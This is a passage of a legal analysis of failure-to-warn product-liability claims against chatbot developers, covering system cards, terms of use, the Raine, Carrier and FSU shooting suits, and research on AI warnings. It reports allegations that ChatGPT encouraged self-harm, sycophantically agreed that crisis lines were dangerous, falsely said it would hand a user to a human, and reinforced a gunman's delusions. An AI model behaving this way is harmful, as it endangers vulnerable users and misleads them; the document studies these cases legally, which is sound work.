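An adult can find ChatGPT's system card online, but could use the product for years without coming across it. Makers need not warn of dangers that users already recognise, so OpenAI might argue that publishing the card made the danger common knowledge. California applies a version of this rule to professionals. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a highly trained air-conditioning technician lost his case because his trade generally knew about the danger of heating a common refrigerant. A safety researcher who uses chatbots might be in a similar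 position, but most adults are not, and posting a long report online doesn't make its contents generally known. Press coverage of the lawsuits probably does more to make the danger known, so the argument is stronger against someone who started using a chatbot in late 2026 than against someone who started in 2024.

OpenAI would also struggle to argue that it can't reach its users. In its *Terms of Use* (2026), it promises at least 30 days' notice, by email or in the product, before it changes the terms in ways that materially harm users' interests. It could use the same channels to warn them of a newly discovered danger.

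When the user is a child, the person who needs the warning may be a parent, as in *Garcia*, the Character.AI case. A parent is even less likely than an adult user to see a model or system card, because the parent may not use the chatbot at all. OpenAI says users must be at least 13, and anyone under 18 needs a parent's or guardian's permission. Parents must therefore decide whether to give permission, but the rule gives them no information about what could go wrong. Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, and a parent who allows that use has not necessarily agreed to the child confiding in the chatbot.

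Marketing can make the problem worse. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reported that Florida sued both in June 2026, alleging that they failed to warn users of ChatGPT's dangers and instead promoted it as safe and reliable, including for children. If the state can prove that, a cautious paragraph in a system card would be a weak defense.

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts and can alert parents to signs of serious distress. The controls came after Adam's death, so the rules on later safety measures may limit their use as evidence in his parents' case. But if OpenAI claimed it had no practical way to reach parents, the family could use the controls to show that it did.

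### The bystander

Bystanders can sometimes recover damages for injuries from a dangerous product they never used. In *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976), a road grader had reversed over a pedestrian, and the Florida Supreme Court allowed bystanders to bring strict liability claims. One of the alleged defects was the lack of an adequate reversing alarm. Such an alarm warns a pedestrian while she still has a chance to get out of the way, but it is hard to see how a system card could help her.

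The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University has raised this problem in a suit against OpenAI. She claims that the company "knew this would happen" (Martin, 2026, *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting*). She alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the accused gunman's delusions and helped him plan the attack, and that OpenAI never warned the public of such a risk. She argues that adequate warnings would have helped users, bystanders, the police and OpenAI itself detect dangerous behaviour earlier.

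In September 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the suit. It argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and owed nobody a warning that might have stopped the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

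OpenAI's argument about warnings could refer to the ordinary duty to describe a product's general dangers, or to a duty to alert someone about a particular user's plans. California imposed a duty like the second on psychotherapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), where a patient had told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman. What OpenAI knew about this gunman matters much more to the second duty. A card has no bearing on that duty, because the developer publishes it without any particular user in mind.

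Even if OpenAI had fulfilled the general duty and every student on campus had read that ChatGPT may reinforce violent delusions, none would have known to stay away from the student union that day. Warning the user is also unlikely to help if he already intends to kill. A warning might help more when the user is deluded and lives with the potential victim, as in the murder-suicide case before Judge Seeborg, because a relative who understood the danger might notice it and seek help. For most bystanders, though, a claim that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT differently or stopped serving the user seems stronger than a claim that it failed to warn.

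### Placement, timing, prominence and language

A document can reach the right person and still fail as a warning because of where or when that person sees it. People are more likely to come across terms of use than a system card, but they generally accept those terms when they open an account. Months later, Adam Raine would not have been thinking about whatever he accepted at the start.

Prominence also depends on the purpose of the text. The clause in OpenAI's 2026 terms that makes users rely on output at their "sole risk" is in capital letters, a common way to make warranty disclaimers conspicuous. But it appears under the heading "Disclaimer of warranties", where someone worried about a troubled teenager has no reason to look. The terms don't spell out the ban on self-harm uses, but require users to follow the linked Usage Policies.

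Chatbots also complicate the question of which language a warning must be in. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a mother who could not read English gave her child aspirin, and the child developed a serious illness mentioned on the label. The California Supreme Court did not require a Spanish warning, even though the company advertised in Spanish, because federal rules required only English. No comparable labelling rule covers general-purpose chatbots. A court might also be less sympathetic to a developer whose chatbot is fluent in Spanish but whose warnings are only in English.

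### OpenAI's defence in *Raine*

OpenAI answered the Raine family's complaint in November 2025 and published a statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the same day. In the court filing, it attributed Adam's death at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted by TechSpot. The company relied on three parts of its terms: users under 18 needed a parent's permission, users accepted output at their sole risk, and users had to follow policies that prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm", as quoted by PC Gamer.

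The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing". He objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to TechSpot. OpenAI also argued that Adam deliberately worked around its safeguards and that ChatGPT referred him to sources of support more than 100 times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Those referrals were better placed and timed than anything in the terms because they appeared during the conversations.

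If Adam used ChatGPT in a way that OpenAI's terms forbade, OpenAI could raise a misuse defence and ask the jury to assign some of the fault to him. But the breach is little evidence that he understood the danger. A teenager who dives into a pool despite a "No diving" sign has broken the rule, but he may think the owner wants to prevent splashing. He would learn of the danger from a sign reading "Shallow water: diving can break your neck". The ban on self-harm uses resembles the first sign, because it includes no warning that the chatbot might encourage self-harm.

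The misuse defence also depends on what OpenAI could foresee. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence to a strict liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. That will be difficult for OpenAI to prove about conversations on suicide, because it had banned them and outside testers had checked GPT-4o's responses on self-harm before Adam began using the model regularly. Emphasising the ban would also help show that OpenAI expected some users to break it.

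Even if the misuse was foreseeable, Adam's conduct may reduce the damages. A jury would ordinarily judge a 16-year-old by what a reasonably careful person of his age and experience would have done, so breaching contractual terms would hurt his case less than it would hurt an adult's.

The other two provisions have similar limits. The age rule could help OpenAI argue that Adam should not have been using ChatGPT without permission, but it doesn't show that his parents knew of any danger. The sole-risk clause is a disclaimer whose intended effect resembles that of OpenAI's rule against seeking tailored legal or medical advice without a professional. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, the lawyer Brenda Leong described that rule as an attempt to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as possible. Such a clause is also hard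 to enforce against a child, because California generally lets minors withdraw from contracts and, if a minor dies, gives that right to his heirs or personal representative.

The clause would be even weaker in the EU, where the revised Product Liability Directive prevents a company from using a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. According to the directive's preamble, warnings alone do not make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances.

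### Notices about errors in Georgia and Italy

Two proceedings have examined notices inside a chatbot's interface more closely. The first is *Walters v. OpenAI*, the defamation case in Georgia. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link he gave it, and OpenAI's interface and terms warned that output might be inaccurate. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and he soon established that the claim was false.

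The court gave OpenAI judgment without a trial. It considered how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the output, and it also counted the repeated warnings as evidence that OpenAI had not been negligent. The judgment also rested on Walters's failure to prove that OpenAI acted with the degree of fault the law requires or that he was entitled to damages.

The notices went to Riehl, although Walters was the one who claimed injury. That was enough in a defamation case, where the harm comes from a reader believing the statement, so a warning that stops the reader from believing it also protects the subject. The same notice may do nothing about psychological harm, because a user can know that ChatGPT gets facts wrong and still become dependent on it, or accept its encouragement when distressed. *Walters* still supports the view that courts will give weight to frequent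 notices in the interface.

The second proceeding concerned the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek's warnings about false output were clear, immediate and understandable enough. The concern was that consumers who don't realise a chatbot can produce false output may make poor choices about whether to use it. In January 2026, the authority announced that it had closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings, including for Italian speakers.

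The authority closed the case by accepting commitments from DeepSeek, without finding that the company had broken the law. It did not have to consider an injured user, the risk of emotional dependence, or whether a better notice would have prevented any physical harm. The outcome would not bind an American court, but a plaintiff might still cite the commitments as evidence that a developer can put clearer warnings in its chat interface, in the user's language, without withdrawing the product.

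## Whether the text is specific, understandable and able to prevent harm

A well-placed and well-timed notice can still fail because of its wording. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. All were open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The survey searched the model cards for safety keywords based on categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and checked whether each model had a usage policy and a licence.

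Nearly all the models (99.6%) had a card, and 75.2% had at least one field about safety, but only 21.2% had a usage policy. The most common safety topics were information security (288 models), chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers (256), and harmful bias (183). Coverage depended more on who developed the model than on how many people downloaded it.

A keyword search can overstate how many cards describe a danger, because it also counts cards that only mention one. Chae and colleagues also found that safety sections frequently rely on general disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests, the failures or the conditions that weaken the safeguards. They give no count of such cards, so this finding is more a judgement than a measurement. The survey also leaves out closed models such as those behind ChatGPT, whose system cards often report many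 more test results.

The warning "may generate harmful content" could refer to an insult, a wrong dose of medicine or encouragement to suicide. A more specific warning would be "In long conversations, this model may give a suicidal person information that helps them hurt themselves, which could be fatal." This version states the danger, who is exposed to it, when it arises and how serious it is. A parent who read it might decide that a depressed teenager should not use the chatbot alone, whereas the first version gives the parent no reason to treat that child differently from any other. A general-purpose model has too many possible failures for a developer to describe each one this way, but that does not justify leaving out a serious failure the developer has already measured.

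### From a test score to a warning

In the August 2025 GPT-5 system card, GPT-4o scored 73.5% on self-harm instructions in conversations with several rounds. *Raine v. OpenAI* describes this as a success rate for "identifying" self-harm content. According to OpenAI's October 2025 addendum, the main metric in these tests comes from another language model, which judges whether each of the tested model's answers contains anything that OpenAI's policy forbids. If the earlier score used the same metric, the grader found a violation in 26.5% of the test cases.

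OpenAI chose those cases because they were hard. In its card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI describes the test conversations as representative of challenging examples from real use, so they do occur, but the score doesn't measure how often. Suppose that a share *h* of real conversations about self-harm are as hard as the test, and that the model fails in a share *f* of the others. Its overall failure rate is then 0.265*h* + *f*(1 − *h*). If *f* is zero, the model fails about once in 3,800 conversations when one in a thousand is that hard, and about once in 38 when one in ten is.

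An average would also mislead the people in most danger. Someone who talks to a chatbot about suicide for hours every day has more of the hard conversations than other users and more chances to receive a bad answer. And a forbidden answer doesn't always lead to an injury, so even a perfect estimate of the failure rate would not give the risk of harm. A user in distress has little use for a percentage. A consumer warning based on the result might read:

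> If you are thinking about suicide or self-harm, do not rely on ChatGPT to keep you safe. In long conversations, its safeguards can fail and it may give you dangerous information, even if it gave you good advice earlier. This could lead to serious injury or death. Talk to someone you trust, or call or text 988 in the United States.

The words "even if it gave you good advice earlier" come from a second source, OpenAI's blog post of August 2025. As quoted in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company gave the example of ChatGPT correctly suggesting a suicide hotline at first, but giving an answer that breaches its safeguards after many messages. The draft does not mention emotional dependence because this score did not measure it. A parent would need a different text, one that says a child may be having such conversations without anyone else knowing.

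The developer would also have to revise the warning as its models changed. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 98.7% for self-harm on a later set of hard tests. The categories have changed since 2025, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but a warning written for GPT-4o might well exaggerate the danger of later models.

### What people do with a notice

For a warning to work, people have to notice it, understand it and then behave differently. Recent studies of AI notices have mostly measured opinions, which are easier to collect than evidence of changed behaviour.

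The respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) largely knew already that AI makes mistakes, and they disliked vague, repeated reminders. They preferred specific instructions, such as "double-check for accuracy". Developers therefore face a difficulty, because an instruction that users like can still be legally inadequate if it leaves out the danger. Telling a suicidal user to double-check for accuracy also seems unlikely to help.

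An experiment on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, is closer to the alleged hazard. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot over eight turns. Some saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the chat, disclosing that the chatbot was AI, that it was sycophantic, or that it was sycophantic and what effect this could have. The two sycophancy labels reduced moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations and slightly reduced people's wish to use it again, but had only a limited effect on how much its advice influenced them.

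Those banners were far more prominent than any system card, so the result is discouraging for anyone who expects a notice to protect users. But the participants had one short conversation about an ordinary dilemma. The experiment did not test whether a warning might work better before a person becomes attached to a chatbot, or worse afterwards.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports a student pilot study in which 52 people rated short passages of advice. Moving the disclaimer or making it bold had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them, and some trusted the advice more because they took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty. The study is weak evidence because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the most influential format. The question probably measured something other than the disclaimer's influence.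 The wider literature is mixed, and *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) cites studies in which disclaimers made people more cautious and less likely to over-rely on AI.

Medical warnings in models' answers have become rarer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models from five developers on 500 medical questions, three times each, and counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The average rate of such statements fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. For questions about mammograms, chest X-rays and skin images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

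The decline looks real, but the starting point is uncertain because GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only 2022 model. Sharma and colleagues also tested the models through their APIs, so they would have missed any notice that an app displays around the answer. Disclaimers also didn't always appear where a mistake could be most dangerous. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its mental health answers but only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions.

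Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, because it does not disclose the model's own limits. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) also recorded disclaimers separately from advice to consult a professional. The study collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models, using cases written from the viewpoint of a clinician, a caregiver or a patient. Many models answered clinicians much as a consulting colleague would, but gave caregivers and patients hedged, simplified advice. Hedging may make a reader more cautious, but it doesn't explain how the model can fail.

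### Too many warnings

Developers can use the evidence on vague, repeated notices to argue against adding more, and courts have shown some sympathy for this argument. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a construction worker who was burned in a propane fire argued that the label on the gas cylinders should have covered more dangers. The federal appeals court disagreed, reasoning that readers have limited attention and each extra item weakens the rest. In *Finn v. G.D. Searle* (1984), the California Supreme Court similarly reasoned that if drug makers had to report every speculative risk, doctors would pay less attention to the specific warnings.

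Chae and colleagues consider the same objection to longer model cards. They accept that compulsory consumer disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information, but reply that model cards are for technically capable readers. This is a reasonable defence of the card as a technical document, though it does not help a developer that wants a court to treat the card as a consumer warning.

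The argument is persuasive against a list of fifty possible harms, or the same sentence under every answer, but much weaker against a warning that appears only when a conversation is both long and about self-harm, because most users would never see it. The defence lawyers writing in Mondaq themselves suggest that companies consider warnings when risk is higher and during long sessions. Such warnings would sometimes interrupt a novelist or a worried friend, which seems a minor drawback given the danger.

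### Reassurance and a human manner

A clear warning can also lose its effect if the maker contradicts it. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), a drug company printed warnings that its antibiotic could cause a fatal blood disease, but promoted the drug so heavily that doctors discounted the warnings. The California Supreme Court held that a jury could find the company liable on that basis. Florida, which alleges that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe, could make a similar argument.

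In chatbot cases, the alleged reassurance also comes from the product itself. The Raine and Carrier complaints both allege that phrases such as "I'm here for you" made GPT-4o seem trustworthy, and that its hotline messages gave a false impression of safety while it kept talking to suicidal users. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23, claim ChatGPT displayed a message about handing him over to a human but did not connect him to anyone.

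Research only partly supports the broader claim that people are less careful with systems that seem human. *Personality over Precision* (2025) cites studies in which people perceived less risk from more humanlike systems and forgave their errors more readily. But *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an experiment in which the most humanlike version of a chatbot seemed more human to users, but not significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious. In Egypt, India and Japan, it did not seem significantly more human either. An expert witness would therefore need evidence about how the particular user responded.

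Alice Carrier's case also shows why telling users that they are talking to a machine may not be enough. According to *Carrier v. OpenAI*, she knew that ChatGPT was not sentient and still felt that the connection was real. She might have learned more from a warning that people can become dependent on ChatGPT even when they know it is an AI than from a notice that it is one.

### Whether a warning would have changed the outcome

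The plaintiff must also prove warning causation, which means showing that an adequate warning would probably have changed what happened. This is difficult because the warning never existed, and in many of these cases the user has died. Some states help plaintiffs with a "heeding presumption". It grew out of comment j to section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which lets a seller that gives a warning assume that people will read and heed it. Courts in Texas, New Jersey and several other states also apply the idea in the plaintiff's favour, presuming that the user would have followed an adequate warning if the maker failed to give one. The maker can rebut this presumption, for example with evidence that the user habitually ignored warnings.

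The California Supreme Court has not adopted the presumption. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2001), a federal court applying California law refused to use it in a suit by a widow whose husband killed himself while taking an antidepressant. She lost because she had no evidence that a stronger warning would have changed his doctor's decision to prescribe the drug. Plaintiffs in San Francisco should therefore expect to need evidence that a stronger warning would have changed what the people involved did.

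*Himes v. Somatics* (2024) may make that somewhat easier. A patient sued the maker of a device for electroconvulsive therapy, alleging that it had failed to warn of permanent memory loss. The California Supreme Court held that she could prove causation even if her doctor would still have recommended the treatment. She had to show that the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning, and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused. OpenAI's users don't go through a doctor, so a court would have to decide whether this objective test applies to them and what prudence means for someone in a mental health crisis.

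In *Carrier v. OpenAI*, the strict liability claim is that adequate warnings would have enabled Alice "to make an informed decision" about using ChatGPT. This is a weak account of causation, because she might have made an informed decision to continue. The complaint adds that proper warnings would have prevented her dangerous reliance on the product. She first used ChatGPT in November 2023 for technical questions, so a warning then might have discouraged her from confiding in it later. According to the complaint, she was emotionally reliant on it by 2025, so a warning at that point would have had to overcome her reliance.

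The Raines have a more concrete theory in *Raine v. OpenAI*. They allege that warnings would have let them prevent or monitor their son Adam's use of ChatGPT, and would have made him more sceptical of it. They can testify about what they would have done, but a jury may suspect hindsight, so evidence of how they supervised his other apps would help. OpenAI could argue that Adam would have found another way to use a chatbot, but it could not argue that his parents ignored a warning, because they never received one.

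OpenAI's best evidence against the claim is its assertion that ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times. The company can argue that if he disregarded that many messages, he would have disregarded another. The family disputes the premise, alleging that ChatGPT often gave no warning, even when a subject first came up. Even if OpenAI's count is right, a crisis referral only directs a person in danger to help, and a product warning would add that the chatbot may increase the danger. Someone who trusts the chatbot more than a hotline may ignore a hundred referrals and still be shaken to learn that the chatbot's own advice is unsafe, though this is far from certain for a person so attached to it.

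Alice's case raises the same issue. In March 2024, ChatGPT advised her to contact someone she trusted, call a crisis line, consider therapy and make a safety plan. The complaint itself calls this response appropriate. But it alleges that in 2025, when she didn't want to call a crisis line, GPT-4o agreed with her and said that such lines could "feel downright dangerous". If that is true, the earlier referrals are weak evidence that she was adequately warned, because the product's later responses contradicted them.

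In September 2025, a group of clinicians urged OpenAI to have ChatGPT tell any suicidal user that it is not human and "cannot provide the support you need", then direct the person to someone they trust or to a crisis line. This message combines a referral with part of a warning, since it discloses a limitation of the product. A full warning would add that ChatGPT's answers can become harmful if the conversation continues.

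### Warnings and safer design

A developer that proves its warning was adequate may still be liable for the design. Under comment l to section 2 of the Restatement (Third), a maker should remove a risk through a safer design if it reasonably can and a warning would leave a significant part of that risk in place. The comment notes that warnings may not reach users, and that users may be inattentive or not motivated enough to follow them. If no reasonable alternative design exists, an adequate warning is normally enough.

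The Texas Supreme Court followed this approach in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic mounted a tyre on a rim of the wrong size, despite a prominent label warning against it, and the tyre exploded. The court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because a safer tyre design was available. The argument is even stronger for chatbots, because a person in crisis is probably less able to follow a warning than a mechanic at work.

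In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family proposes two alternative designs: refusing to discuss self-harm, as they allege ChatGPT's rules required until May 2024, and ending dangerous conversations automatically. They note that ChatGPT already refused some requests for copyrighted material. OpenAI can answer that refusing to talk to a suicidal person may leave them more isolated, so the refusal rule was not clearly safer. A model that stays in the conversation without giving harmful answers might be a better alternative. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on its October 2025 update, which raised its default model's score on self-harm instructions from 80.5% to 89.0%. California courts apply their own design tests and need not follow comment l, but if the judge admits evidence of such an improvement, it could help a plaintiff prove that a safer design was feasible.

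In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive applies a single test, which is whether the product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The circumstances a court must consider include how the maker presents and labels the product, its design, its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning and the needs of its intended users. The directive's preamble states that a warning cannot make a defective product safe and that a maker cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. That would rule out relying on a long system card as a complete defence.

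The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm and makes causation easier to prove. If a claimant shows that the product was defective and that the damage is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage, though the maker can rebut this. A European claimant who proves that a chatbot's design was defective would therefore not have to prove that anyone would have followed a better warning.
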